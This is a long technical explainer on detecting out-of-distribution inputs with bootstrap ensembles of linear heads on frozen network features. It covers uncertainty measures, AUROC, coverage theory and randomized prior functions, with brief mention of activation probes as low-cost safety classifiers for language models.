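# Out-of-distribution detection with bootstrap ensembles over frozen learned features

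## What is a bootstrap ensemble on frozen features, and what is it meant to detect?

A bootstrap ensemble on frozen features is a method for detecting when a trained neural network has received an input unlike those it learned from. For example, a network trained on photographs of cats and dogs outputs a probability for "cat" and a probability for "dog", which must add up to one. Given a photograph of an aeroplane, it cannot output "neither", and it may well put 95% on "dog". A detector adds a score that should be high for the aeroplane and low for an ordinary dog, so that a person or another program can step in. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same example and argues that nobody should expect a classifier trained only on cats and dogs to supply such a score reliably.

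The ensemble method scores an input by how much many small predictors disagree about it. The predictors all use the same network's internal computations, but each learns from a slightly different version of the training data. They should agree on a typical dog. The hope is that they will disagree on an aeroplane, because the training data don't determine what to predict for it.

*On Last-Layer Algorithms for Classification* (Brosse, Riquelme and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of what the spread of predictions can add to their average. Its network sorted small colour pictures into 100 classes. It labelled a chimpanzee correctly with an average probability of 0.9999, and the individual predictions were nearly identical. It labelled a seal as a worm with an average probability of 0.90, which looks trustworthy, but the individual predictions varied widely. (These predictors came from a noisy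 form of training, not from resampling, but their spread is interpreted the same way.) Because the seal belonged to a class the network knew, the wide spread was a sign of a probable mistake, not of an out-of-distribution picture.

### Features, heads and resampling

A classification network transforms its input layer by layer, and the last hidden layer produces a list of numbers: 512 of them in the network that mislabelled the seal, 4,032 in a larger one that Brosse and colleagues used for bigger photographs. The function that takes an input x to this list is the feature map, written φ(x), and the numbers are the features. On top of the features sits a head, a small predictor, usually linear, that turns them into an output. For a classifier the head multiplies the features by a matrix W, adds a vector b, and applies the softmax, a function that converts arbitrary scores into probabilities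 summing to one:

p(y | x) = softmax(W φ(x) + b)

Freezing means holding the weights of the feature map fixed while the heads learn.

The many versions of the training data come from the bootstrap, which Efron (1979) introduced in *Bootstrap Methods* to estimate how much a statistic, such as a median, would have varied if the sample had come out differently. Collecting more samples is usually impossible, so Efron drew new ones from the original sample of n observations by making n draws with replacement, with every observation equally likely at each draw. From five photographs A to E, one such resample might be B, B, C, E, A. When n is large, each resample misses about 37% of the original examples, because the chance that n draws all miss a given example is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, which approaches 1/e. The spread of the medians computed from many resamples approximates how much the median would vary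 across fresh samples.

A bootstrap ensemble recomputes the head. It trains each of K heads on its own resample of feature-and-label pairs, and their K predictions on a new input correspond to Efron's recomputed medians. Efron's reasoning concerns repeated samples from one fixed distribution. Applied to heads, it describes how the predictor would have varied if it had been trained on other photographs of cats and dogs. It does not address aeroplanes, so using the spread of the predictions to detect them needs its own evidence.

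The bootstrap ensemble is one kind of last-layer ensemble, which is any set of heads on one shared feature map. The heads can differ through resampling, random starting weights or a penalty for similarity. A deep ensemble consists of several whole networks trained separately, so their features differ as well.

### What disagreement measures

Some uncertainty about a label remains however much data we collect. If half of all photographs with a certain blur show cats and half show dogs, the right prediction for such a photograph is 50–50, and a million more photographs will not change it. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, or noise in the outcome. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data or knowledge. *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles* (Gillis, Spadon and colleagues, 2026) describes it as uncertainty that vanishes with unlimited data from the training distribution, and as the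 kind that matters for detecting unfamiliar inputs.

Disagreement among the heads is the usual estimate of it. The simplest measure is the variance of the heads' predictions. Writing p_k for the probability of "cat" from head k, and p̄ for the average over all K heads:

variance = (1/K) Σ (p_k − p̄)²

The other common measure, mutual information, uses entropy, a measure of how undecided a set of probabilities is. Entropy is 0 bits when one class has all the probability and 1 bit for an even split between two classes. The formula takes the entropy of the mean prediction and subtracts the mean entropy of the separate predictions:

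mutual information = H(p̄) − (1/K) Σ H(p_k)

The entropy of the mean stands for the total uncertainty, and the mean entropy for the part due to noise. What is left over is large only when the heads conflict. With two heads the arithmetic is short (entropies in bits):

| Probability of "cat" from each head | Mean | Variance | Entropy of the mean | Mean entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
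| 0.90 and 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.50 and 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.03 |
| 0.79 and 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.09 |

Two heads that both predict 50–50 have the same average as two heads that each give all their probability to a different class. The average alone therefore can't distinguish a blurred photograph from one on which the heads disagree. *Fast and reliable uncertainty quantification with neural network ensembles* (2024) makes this point with ensembles of four, and adds that a single network always scores zero on the epistemic part of uncertainty. That part measures disagreement between members, so a hundred identical heads would also score zero.

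The last two rows have equal variance, but the mutual information is about three times as large for the pair near certainty. Going from 79% to 99% moves the odds from roughly 4 to 1 to 99 to 1, a much larger change than going from 50% to 70%. According to *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024), the two measures roughly agree when each member's predictive distribution is close to a bell curve of roughly constant width, and differ otherwise. The choice of measure can therefore change which inputs rank as most suspicious.

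Calling either number "epistemic uncertainty" is somewhat loose. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) describes mutual information as the drop in uncertainty about the label from knowing the model's parameters, which assumes a Bayesian setting where the parameters are random. Bootstrap heads are not exact draws from a Bayesian posterior, and Brosse and colleagues concede that the Bayesian theory may not hold exactly for two-stage training. The formula still measures spread among the heads, but it remains unclear what that spread is evidence of.

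Li and colleagues go further, arguing that even a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would only address which of the known labels is correct, not whether any of them applies. With unlimited images of cats and dogs, a classifier's uncertainty about its own parameters would go to zero, but it could still be given an image of an aeroplane. This argument assumes unlimited data, and heads trained on a finite set may still disagree in plenty of useful ways. But it does rule out treating agreement among the heads as equivalent to familiarity of the input.

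### Grading a detector

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one drawn from a different distribution than the training data. Some OOD inputs still belong to a class in the training data. For a network trained on photographs of cats and dogs, a cartoon of a cat is out of distribution, but "cat" is still the right label, and Li and colleagues point out that users may prefer a network that handles the cartoon to one that flags it. Other OOD inputs, such as a photograph of an aeroplane, belong to new classes, so none of the network's labels is right. Researchers call inputs from new classes "near" if they are similar in kind to the training data, as a wolf would be for this network, and "far" if they are plainly different, as the aeroplane is. There is no standard cutoff, so researchers choose the boundary for each experiment. Gillis and colleagues, for instance, train on five of the ten classes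 in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, and treat the other five as near and SVHN, a set of house-number images, as far.

The most common metric for an OOD detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Suppose three familiar photographs have disagreement scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.10, and three OOD photographs have scores of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.30. The OOD photograph scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score OOD inputs lower than familiar ones.

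A working detector needs a threshold, which AUROC does not use. The false-positive rate at 95% detection is the share of familiar inputs the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs. Li and colleagues instead use the abbreviation FPR@95 for the share of OOD inputs that pass when the threshold is set so that 95% of familiar inputs pass. Lower is better in both versions, but the numbers are not interchangeable. Li and colleagues' version is closer to how a threshold could be set in practice, since familiar examples are available beforehand and OOD examples generally are not.

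Neither grade reflects how rare unfamiliar inputs are, a weakness that Brosse and colleagues note for AUROC. If 100 of 100,000 inputs are unfamiliar, a detector that catches 95% of them and flags 10% of the rest raises 95 correct alarms and 9,990 false ones.

### Coverage, answer rate and detection

The word "coverage" causes trouble here, because it has two unrelated meanings and neither of them is detection.

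Suppose the heads estimate a dog's weight from its photograph, and 400 of the training dogs have nearly the same features. Their weights average 20 kg, with a standard deviation of 4 kg. An interval for the mean prediction is meant to contain the average weight of all dogs that look like these. At the 95% level it extends about 1.96 × 4/√400, or 0.4 kg, to either side, and it shrinks as more such dogs are added to the training set. An interval for the outcome is meant to contain the weight of the particular dog in the picture. If weights follow a bell curve, it must extend nearly 8 kg to either side, however many dogs the training set holds. Coverage is the probability that an interval contains its target, and both intervals can have 95% coverage of their own targets. The spread of bootstrap heads corresponds to the interval for the mean. If it were used as a forecast for individual dogs,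 about 92% of their weights would fall outside it.

Brosse and colleagues use "coverage" in the other sense, for the share of inputs that a classifier answers when it may also abstain. "Answer rate" is a less confusing name. They also report the error rate among the answered inputs, which falls quickly as the classifier answers less if the confidence score is good. A classifier might abstain on blurred images, answer 80% of its inputs with few mistakes on cats and dogs, and still answer "dog" for every aeroplane.

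Detection depends on ranking unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones, and it can fail completely even when coverage is perfect. If every photograph gets the same interval, 12 to 28 kg, about 95% of the dogs' weights in the example will fall inside it, but the constant width can't separate strange photographs from familiar ones, so the AUROC is 0.5. Coverage can also fail when detection is perfect. If the interval widths rank every aeroplane above every dog, dividing all the widths by ten leaves the ranking and the AUROC unchanged, but coverage collapses. A theorem about coverage is therefore no evidence of detection, nor does a high AUROC show that the intervals have the right coverage. Coverage of the outcome isn't even defined for the aeroplane, because the photograph has no dog whose weight could fall inside the interval.

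### One pass through the network

People use the method mostly because it takes less computation than a deep ensemble. Training a deep ensemble of K networks takes K times the computation of training one, and so does each prediction, though Gillis and colleagues still call it the gold standard for epistemic uncertainty. Heads on a frozen feature map need only one pass through the network, because they all take the same φ(x) as input. With 512 features and two classes, each head has 1,026 adjustable numbers, so a hundred heads have about 100,000. Heads get larger with more classes, and with 4,032 features and 1,000 classes, each has about four million.

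Developers of language models already reuse internal activations in this way to build monitors that need little extra compute. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained single linear heads, called probes, to detect prompts seeking help with biological weapons. The probes added virtually no compute and performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that a later two-stage safety system adds about 1% compute, compared with 23.7% for its predecessor.

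Sharing features saves computation, but *LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) observes that the heads can then differ only in the final linear step, so their disagreement cannot reflect uncertainty about whether the features themselves are relevant. If the feature map sends an aeroplane and a dog to the same point, each head gives the same output for both.

### Where agreement could mislead

The most common danger is distribution shift, which happens when, for example, cameras or users change and new inputs no longer resemble the examples used to train the heads and set the threshold. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which tested probes for detecting cyber misuse, concludes that robustness to distribution shift remains a difficult problem for them.

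Adversarial inputs are a harder test, because an attacker can search for inputs on which the heads agree. Cunningham and colleagues did not test their probes against attackers who target them directly. They say probes could be less robust to such attacks than separate classifiers, partly because a probe is built into the model under attack.

The ensemble can also miss out-of-distribution inputs because of the feature map. Training a network to tell cats from dogs encourages features that separate the two, but does little to preserve information that distinguishes both from an aeroplane. If φ(x) lacks that information, resampling the heads cannot restore it.

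## How is the ensemble built, and where does its disagreement come from?

Building the ensemble takes four steps:

1. Run every training input through the frozen network once, and store its features next to its label.
2. Draw K resamples of this table, each by picking n of its n rows at random with replacement.
3. Fit one head to each resample.
4. For a new input, compute φ(x) once, apply all K heads to it, and take the spread of their outputs as the score.

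Only steps 1 and 4 use the large network. CIFAR-100, the set of small pictures in 100 classes that included the mislabelled seal, has 50,000 training images. With 512 features per image, the table holds about 26 million numbers, or roughly 100 megabytes, which is small enough for an ordinary computer to fit the heads.

Brosse and colleagues use softmax heads of the kind described above. Each head starts at the weights of the network's original last layer, rather than at random values, and then trains on its own resample by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights slightly after each small batch of examples. They tried both 10 and 100 heads, but only 10 on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. They say each head trains until convergence, but they list a setting of 10 epochs (passes through the data), which doesn't guarantee it. Whether the heads converge affects how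 much they disagree.

Using more heads gives a more precise estimate of their disagreement. If the heads' outputs follow a bell curve, a standard deviation estimated from 10 heads is typically off by about 24%, and one estimated from 100 by about 7%.

Each head trains on a resample that contains about 63% of the distinct training examples, some of them repeated. Suppose the training set contains a single hairless cat. In an ensemble of 100, about 63 heads train on that picture and 37 don't. If training on it changes the prediction, the heads will disagree about the next hairless cat. Leaving out one tabby barely changes the predictions, because every resample contains many others.

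### Reweighting examples and resampling residuals

Drawing a row twice has the same effect as doubling its weight in the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Shin, Cho and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bootstrapper*, write the bootstrap this way. Head k minimises

(1/n) Σ cᵢ × loss(head's output at φ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where cᵢ is the number of copies of example i. Other random weights with an average of one can replace the counts. Shin and colleagues draw them from a Dirichlet distribution, which makes every weight positive, so no head loses an example altogether.

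This form also shows which examples cause disagreement. Take a linear head that predicts a number and learns by least squares. Let ŵ be the weights fitted to the full data, and let eᵢ be the residual, the gap between the outcome yᵢ and the fitted value. To a first approximation,

w_k ≈ ŵ + A⁻¹ Σ (cᵢ − 1) eᵢ φ(xᵢ), with A = Σ φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ

A training example makes the heads disagree only if its bootstrap weight differs between them and the full-data fit has some error on it. If the full-data fit has no errors, every head matches it, as long as each resample still determines all of the head's parameters.

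The variance of the weights sets the overall size of the disagreement. Copy counts and Dirichlet weights both have a variance close to 1, so they produce about the same spread. *Ensembles for Uncertainty Estimation* (Dwaracherla, Wen and colleagues, 2022) uses weights that equal 1/p with probability p and zero otherwise, which have variance (1 − p)/p. This variance is 1 at p = 0.5 but only 0.11 at p = 0.9, where the spread shrinks to about a third. A threshold chosen for weights with variance 1 would therefore be wrong for weights with p = 0.9.

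Statisticians call the ordinary method the pairs bootstrap, because each draw keeps an input and its outcome together. *Diffusion Bootstrap for High-Dimensional Linear Models* (2026) lists it and the residual bootstrap as the two classical procedures for linear models. The residual bootstrap keeps every input and changes only the outcomes. It fits one head to all the data, collects the residuals, and creates each new data set by adding a randomly drawn residual to every fitted value. Every head therefore trains on the hairless cat, but with a different outcome. Moving residuals between inputs assumes that the noise is similar for all of them, which the pairs bootstrap does not require. Class labels have no residuals that can be moved between inputs, so the nearest equivalent is to draw new labels from the fitted probabilities.

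When there are many features relative to examples, the weights vary too much under the pairs bootstrap and too little under the residual bootstrap. *Finite Sample Valid Inference via Calibrated Bootstrap* (2024) shows this pattern in a simulated regression, and *Can we trust the bootstrap in high-dimension?* (2016) also reports it. With 300 features and 1,000 examples, a resample of pairs has only about 632 distinct examples from which to estimate 300 weights, so the weights vary more than they would across fresh samples. The residual bootstrap resamples residuals that are too small, because the 300 fitted weights have already absorbed about 30% of the noise variance.

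### Why random starts are not enough

Deep ensembles usually don't resample the training data. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained every network on the full data from a different random start, and found that the bootstrap made performance worse. A deep network's loss has many local minima, so different starts can produce different networks without resampling. The bootstrap also leaves out about 37% of the examples for each network, which makes each network weaker.

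With a penalty on large weights, the usual losses for a linear head are strictly convex, meaning that they curve upward in every direction and have at most one minimum. Training to convergence therefore reaches the same weights from any starting point. For linear regression, Proposition 2 of Dwaracherla and colleagues states that the data completely determine the fitted weights if neither the outcomes nor the penalty varies randomly between heads. A hundred heads trained from different random starts would then be identical and never disagree. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues recommend the bootstrap as a source of diversity when the learner solves a convex problem.

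The argument holds only if training runs to convergence and the loss is not flat in any direction. Otherwise, some trace of the random start remains. For example, if a feature is zero in every training example, no example affects its weight, and without a penalty each head keeps that weight's initial value. Heads with random starts would then disagree about a new input that activates the feature, which is what a detector needs. In the recipe of Brosse and colleagues, all the heads start from the same trained weights, so they would agree.

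### When the classes separate perfectly

The loss of a logistic head (the two-class version of softmax) may have no minimum. For example, if a single feature equals −1 for every cat and +1 for every dog, and the head has one weight w and no intercept, the average loss is log(1 + e⁻ʷ). This is 0.31 at w = 1, 0.007 at w = 5 and 0.00005 at w = 10, and it keeps falling as w grows. With many features, the loss also has no minimum whenever a flat boundary separates all the training cats from all the training dogs. This is realistic because the network learned its features by separating these same examples.

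Resampling doesn't help, because any resample of separable data that includes both classes is also separable. In the one-feature example, every picture has the same loss, so heads that start from the same weights follow the same path whatever their resamples. Heads can disagree when the features are less tidy. As gradient descent continues, the boundary approaches the one with the widest margin, which depends only on the few examples closest to it. If three examples determine that boundary, about a quarter of resamples (0.63³) contain all three, and the heads trained on those resamples all approach the same boundary.

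The out-of-distribution score then depends on when training stops. In the one-feature example, training a thousand times longer adds about 7 to the weight. Two heads with raw scores of 7 and 14 for "dog" output probabilities of 0.9991 and 0.999999, so the variance of their probabilities is only about 0.0000002 even though one raw score is double the other. Measuring the spread of the raw scores instead would preserve this difference, but the result would still depend on when training stops.

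A penalty of (λ/2)w² restores a finite optimum, whose location depends on λ. In the example, λ = 0.06 gives w = 2 and λ = 0.0013 gives w = 5. Two teams could therefore use the same network, data and resamples and still get quite different disagreement scores if they regularised the heads differently or stopped training at different points.

### The variance at a new input

For linear regression heads the disagreement has an exact formula. Head k outputs w_kᵀφ(x), which differs from the average head's output by (w_k − w̄)ᵀφ(x). Squaring this difference and averaging over the heads gives

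variance at x = φ(x)ᵀ Σ φ(x)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the fitted weights. The approximation for w_k above supplies Σ. Since the resampling weights have a variance of about 1 and are nearly independent,

Σ ≈ A⁻¹ (Σᵢ eᵢ² φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ) A⁻¹

If the noise has the same variance σ² everywhere, the middle factor is roughly σ²A, and the expression reduces to σ²A⁻¹.

Suppose the heads learn to predict an animal's weight in kilograms, relative to the average, from 100 pet photographs. The noise variance is 1, and there are two uncorrelated features with mean zero. The first reflects ear shape, which varies a lot, and has a second moment (average square) of 1. The second reflects bare metal, which appears in the photographs only as an occasional collar tag, and has a second moment of 0.01. Then A is diag(100, 1), the matrix with those numbers on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and Σ is about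 diag(0.01, 1). The heads' predictions have a standard deviation of 0.1 kg for an input with features (1, 0), an ordinary ear shape, and 1 kg for one with features (0, 1), a strong metal signal with no ears. An aeroplane with the second set of features would therefore score ten times as high as a pet with the first, without any aeroplane labels in training.

This score is closely related to the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the training average in units of the training data's own spread. With μ the mean of the features and C their covariance matrix,

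d² = (φ(x) − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ)

The pet is at distance 1 and the aeroplane at distance 10, because the metal feature has a standard deviation of only 0.1. When the features have mean zero, A equals nC, so the heads' variance is (σ²/n)d². If each head also fits an intercept, the variance is (σ²/n)(1 + d²) whatever the features' mean. A large ensemble of such heads therefore ranks inputs in the same order as the Mahalanobis distance and has the same AUROC. The outcomes affect only the overall scale of the variance, so there is little reason to train the heads in this special case. The two scores can rank inputs differently when the noise varies between inputs, when the heads are classifiers, or when a detector measures the distance to the nearest class average, as Mahalanobis detectors commonly do.

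The last-layer Laplace approximation leads to nearly the same formula from a Bayesian starting point. It fits one head with a penalty on large weights, which corresponds to a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before any data. It then approximates the posterior, the distribution after the data, by a bell curve centred on the fitted weights. The covariance is the inverse of the curvature of the penalised loss:

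Σ = (A/σ² + I/s²)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix and s is the prior standard deviation of each weight. The variance at x is again φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x). For a logistic head, each example's contribution to the curvature is multiplied by p(1 − p), where p is its fitted probability. On well-separated data these factors approach zero, so the prior mostly determines Σ.

The heads of a finite ensemble can agree exactly in most directions of feature space, a weakness that both closed formulas avoid. With one output per head, the deviations of 10 heads from their average span at most nine directions. In a space of 512 features, that leaves at least 503 directions in which all 10 heads agree, whatever the training data. More heads reduce this number, and so do more classes, because each head then has more outputs.

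Early stopping can reverse the order of the scores as well as shrink them. If the heads all start at the full-data fit and train on squared loss, their spread in a direction with second moment m is about 1 − exp(−tm) times its value at convergence, where t is the learning rate times the number of steps, ignoring noise from small batches. On CIFAR-100, Brosse and colleagues used batches of 128, so 10 epochs took about 3,900 steps, and they searched learning rates from 0.01 down to 0.00001. After that many steps at a rate of 0.01, the aeroplane's standard deviation in the two-feature example is 0.32 instead of 1, while the pet's stays at 0.1. At 0.00001, the pet's is 0.004 and the aeroplane's is only 0.0004, because the heads have hardly begun to move in the direction where data are scarce. Their real heads were classifiers, so these figures are only illustrative, but logistic loss has at most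 a quarter of the curvature of squared loss, which makes training in such directions even slower.

### Directions with no data

Now suppose that no training photograph contains any metal, so the second feature is always zero. Under the formula σ²A⁻¹, the disagreement at (0, 1) grows without limit as that feature's second moment falls towards zero. At exactly zero, however, A has no inverse, and the disagreement depends on how the heads are trained. Ridge regression, which adds a penalty on squared weights, gives the metal feature a weight of zero in every head, as does the minimum-norm solution, which has the smallest weights among those that fit the data best. All the heads therefore make the same prediction for the aeroplane, even though the training data never contained its metal feature.

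Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, ran into this problem when they used disagreement to direct exploration. *Bootstrapped Thompson Sampling and Deep Exploration* (Osband and Van Roy, 2015) added artificial data to the bootstrap so that its output would also reflect a prior. *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN* (Osband, Blundell and colleagues, 2016) put several heads on one shared network, with each head estimating the future reward of every available action in a game. The program picked a head at random at the start of each episode and followed it to the end, so disagreement between heads made its behaviour vary across episodes.

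This method is an ancestor of the ensemble described here, but its shared network kept learning along with its heads. Random masks decided which heads trained on which data. Results on Atari video games were similar whatever share of the data each head received, so the final version trained all 10 heads on all the data, without resampling. Osband and colleagues attributed the remaining diversity to the heads' random initialization, and suggested that small initial differences could grow because each head learned from its own changing estimates of future reward. Heads fitted to fixed labels on frozen features lack this mechanism. Osband and colleagues also warned that a shared network lowers the diversity between heads. *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (Lin, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) later measured this effect on four Atari games and found that votes varied less among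 members that shared more layers. Heads on a frozen feature map share every layer except the last.

Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) show in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the members of a bootstrap ensemble can agree even far from their training data. They fitted small networks to 11 points spaced evenly between −1 and 1, with an outcome of zero at every point except the last. The ensemble's predictions spread apart to the right of the data because about 35% of resamples would have missed the one non-zero point. To the left, the predictions stayed together however far the input moved, because resampling did not change the zero outcomes there. Similarly, if a reinforcement learning program has never received a reward, its heads can all predict zero everywhere, which leaves no disagreement to drive exploration.

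### Prior functions

Their remedy is to give each ensemble member a prior function, a random function that stays fixed throughout training. Member k has prior function p_k and learns a function f_k so that f_k + p_k fits the training data. Near the training data, f_k has to cancel the random part, so the members agree. Away from the data, nothing forces this cancellation, so the members' different prior functions make their predictions differ.

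For a linear head, a random anchor does the same job. Each head draws a random weight vector a_k, and the penalty pulls its weights towards a_k instead of towards zero. It also adds fresh noise to the outcomes. Head k minimises

Σ (ỹᵢ − wᵀφ(xᵢ))²/σ² + |w − a_k|²/s²

where ỹᵢ is the outcome plus Gaussian noise of variance σ², and each entry of a_k is Gaussian with standard deviation s. Writing B for A/σ² + I/s², the solution is

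w_k = B⁻¹ (Σ ỹᵢφ(xᵢ)/σ² + a_k/s²)

The random noise contributes A/σ² to the covariance of the bracketed term, and the anchor contributes I/s². These sum to B, so the covariance of the weights is B⁻¹BB⁻¹ = B⁻¹. The weights therefore have exactly the same covariance as the Bayesian posterior, and they also have the same mean.

Osband and colleagues proved that, when the noise is constant, each head is an exact random draw from the posterior. Proposition 1 of Dwaracherla and colleagues extends this result to noise whose variance changes from input to input, provided that the variance is known and each example is weighted by the inverse of its noise variance. The proposition assumes that the outcome is linear in the features, with Gaussian noise and the stated prior. It covers training on perturbed outcomes but not on resampled pairs, and it does not cover softmax heads.

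The table applies this to the two-feature example. It shows the standard deviation of the heads' predictions for the aeroplane at (0, 1), for different amounts of metal in the training photographs. The ridge penalty and the prior standard deviation are both 1. In the first column, all heads start from the same point and train to the end.

| Second moment of the metal feature | Bootstrap, no penalty | Bootstrap, ridge penalty | Anchors, no bootstrap | Bootstrap and anchors |
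|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 0.0001 | 10.00 | 0.10 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With an ordinary ridge penalty, disagreement peaks as data become scarcer, then starts to fall well before the data run out completely. As a result, a metal feature with a second moment of 0.0001 gets the same score as one with a second moment of 1. Anchors prevent this fall. The squares of the ridge and anchor columns add up to the square of the last column because resampling and anchors are independent sources of spread. The main source shifts from resampling to anchors as data become scarce.

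The 1.00 in the bottom row is the standard deviation chosen for the anchors and doesn't come from the data. Doubling that standard deviation would double the score. Dwaracherla and colleagues found that performance in their tests depended on the prior's scale, but wasn't very sensitive to it once it was in roughly the right range.

The form of the prior also matters in whole networks. Osband and colleagues compared anchoring the weights to adding prior functions in an exploration task where only one sequence of moves earned a reward. The two methods are equivalent for linear models, but only adding prior functions worked on the large versions of the task.

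### What the bootstrap adds to a prior

Since anchors alone already produce disagreement about the aeroplane, the bootstrap may look dispensable. Theorem 1 of Dwaracherla and colleagues measures what is lost without it. The theorem concerns linear regression with anchors whose average prediction matches the posterior's, and it gives a lower bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true posterior and the distribution of the heads. This divergence is a standard measure of mismatch that equals zero only for identical distributions. On average over data sets it is at least

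½ Σ ln((1 + nγ̄)/(1 + nγᵢ))

where γᵢ is the expected signal-to-noise ratio in direction i of feature space and γ̄ is the average of these ratios. The bound is zero when all the ratios are equal and grows as they diverge.

Anchors without noise have a covariance proportional to Σ², not to the posterior covariance Σ. Squaring exaggerates the differences in variance between directions, and a single scale for the anchors can't undo that. In the original example, with second moments of 1 and 0.01, the bound is about 1.3. The best single scale gives standard deviations of 0.07 for the pet and 3.6 for the aeroplane, compared with 0.10 and 0.71 under the exact posterior. These are poor estimates of uncertainty, but a detector using them would still rank the aeroplane far above the pet. The theorem therefore gives a good reason to keep the bootstrap if the size of the spread matters, and a weaker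 one if only the ranking matters.

Their experiments, which used ensembles of whole networks, are consistent with this account. They scored each ensemble on predictions for single inputs and on joint predictions for several inputs, because averaging single predictions can hide disagreement. Suppose two heads classify two nearly identical photographs. If each head gives "cat" a 50% probability for each photograph, the ensemble gives "both are cats" 25%. If one head gives "cat" 100% and the other gives it 0%, the ensemble gives "both are cats" 50%. The average for a single photograph is 50% in both cases. On randomly generated classification problems, prior functions clearly improved the joint predictions but not the single ones. The bootstrap added no further improvement when they tuned the settings for each problem separately. It did help when they used one setting for all problems, and when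 they changed a quarter of the labels in one class, so that noise differed between inputs.

On CIFAR-10, the bootstrap gave no advantage over well-tuned prior functions, and dropping half the examples from each network's training set hurt performance. After the experimenters mislabelled a quarter of the images in five of the ten classes, the prior functions they used had almost no effect, while milder bootstraps that kept each example with probability 0.75 or 0.9 improved the joint predictions. These scores all come from ordinary test images, so they measure the quality of the uncertainty estimates on familiar data, not how well the ensemble detects unfamiliar inputs.

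An anchor on a frozen feature map can only act through φ(x). It makes the heads disagree about the metal feature because the network still computes that feature, even if no training photograph activated it. It can't separate an aeroplane from a dog if the two have the same features. A prior function that takes the raw image, such as a small random network, could give them different outputs. But each head would then have to cancel its random function on the training images using only φ(x), and wherever it couldn't, the ensemble would disagree about ordinary cats and dogs as well.

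## What does the bootstrap's coverage guarantee promise, and on what assumptions?

The classical theory of the bootstrap treats a fitted head as an estimate. Training on n examples gives weights ŵ, which approximate target weights w₀, the weights that training would reach with unlimited data from the same distribution. Nobody can observe the error ŵ − w₀, but anyone can compute how far the resampled heads w_k lie from ŵ. For large n, the two kinds of difference behave alike:

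√n(w_k − ŵ), with the data held fixed, has nearly the same distribution as √n(ŵ − w₀)

The factor √n keeps both quantities from shrinking to zero as n grows. Suppose 95% of the heads predict a dog's weight within 0.4 kg of the full-data head's prediction. Then, across repeated training sets, the full-data head's prediction should fall within 0.4 kg of the target's about 95% of the time, so an interval of ±0.4 kg around the full-data head's prediction has about 95% coverage.

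Bickel and Freedman (1981), in *Some Asymptotic Theory for the Bootstrap*, proved that this approximation becomes exact in the limit for a large class of statistics, and also gave counter-examples. The result closest to a head comes from Freedman (1981), in *Bootstrapping Regression Models*, which covers least-squares regression. For the pairs bootstrap, Freedman assumed that the input-outcome pairs are independent draws from one distribution with finite fourth moments, which excludes very heavy tails. He also assumed that the number of features stays fixed as n grows, and that the matrix S = E[φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ] is positive definite, meaning that the data vary in every direction of feature space. Both quantities above then approach a bell curve with mean zero and covariance

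S⁻¹ M S⁻¹, with M = E[e² φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ] and e = y − w₀ᵀφ(x)

This is the large-sample version of the earlier formula for the heads' disagreement. It holds even if the noise level varies between inputs and the true relationship isn't linear. The residual bootstrap requires the linear model to be correct and the noise level to be the same for all inputs.

The theorem holds only in the limit of large samples, so it does not guarantee that 95% intervals have 95% coverage at any finite sample size. Rank-based methods such as conformal calibration give guarantees for finite samples.

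### What the interval covers

The target w₀ is the weight vector that minimises the expected squared error E(y − wᵀφ(x))². Its prediction w₀ᵀφ(x), called the best linear predictor, equals the true mean outcome only if that mean is linear in the features. Suppose a single feature z is spread evenly between −1 and 1 and the true mean is z². The best straight line is then flat at 1/3. At z = 0, where the true mean is 0, the interval narrows around 1/3 as the data accumulate. Its coverage of the best linear predictor approaches 95%, but its coverage of the true mean approaches zero. The gap can be much larger far from the training data. At z = 3, the line still predicts 1/3, but the true mean is 9.

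A prediction interval, which is meant to cover the next outcome, uses the sum of the heads' variance at x, φ(x)ᵀΣφ(x), and the outcome's noise variance, σ²(x). In the earlier example of 400 similar dogs, the standard deviation is 0.2 kg for the heads and 4 kg for the noise, which combine to 4.005 kg. Doubling the heads' standard deviation would raise the total only to 4.02 kg, so good coverage of outcomes is weak evidence that the heads' spread is right.

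For a classifier, the bootstrap interval is meant to cover the probability that the best softmax head would assign. An interval of 0.88 to 0.92 for "dog" is an estimate of where that probability lies, and it can have perfect coverage even if the animal is not a dog.

The best linear predictor is defined for any feature vector, so the theorem also applies to the aeroplane. The interval can correctly cover the probability of "dog" that a head trained on unlimited examples of cats and dogs would give the aeroplane, but that probability does not indicate whether the input belongs to either class.

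### Dependence, missing optima and too few heads

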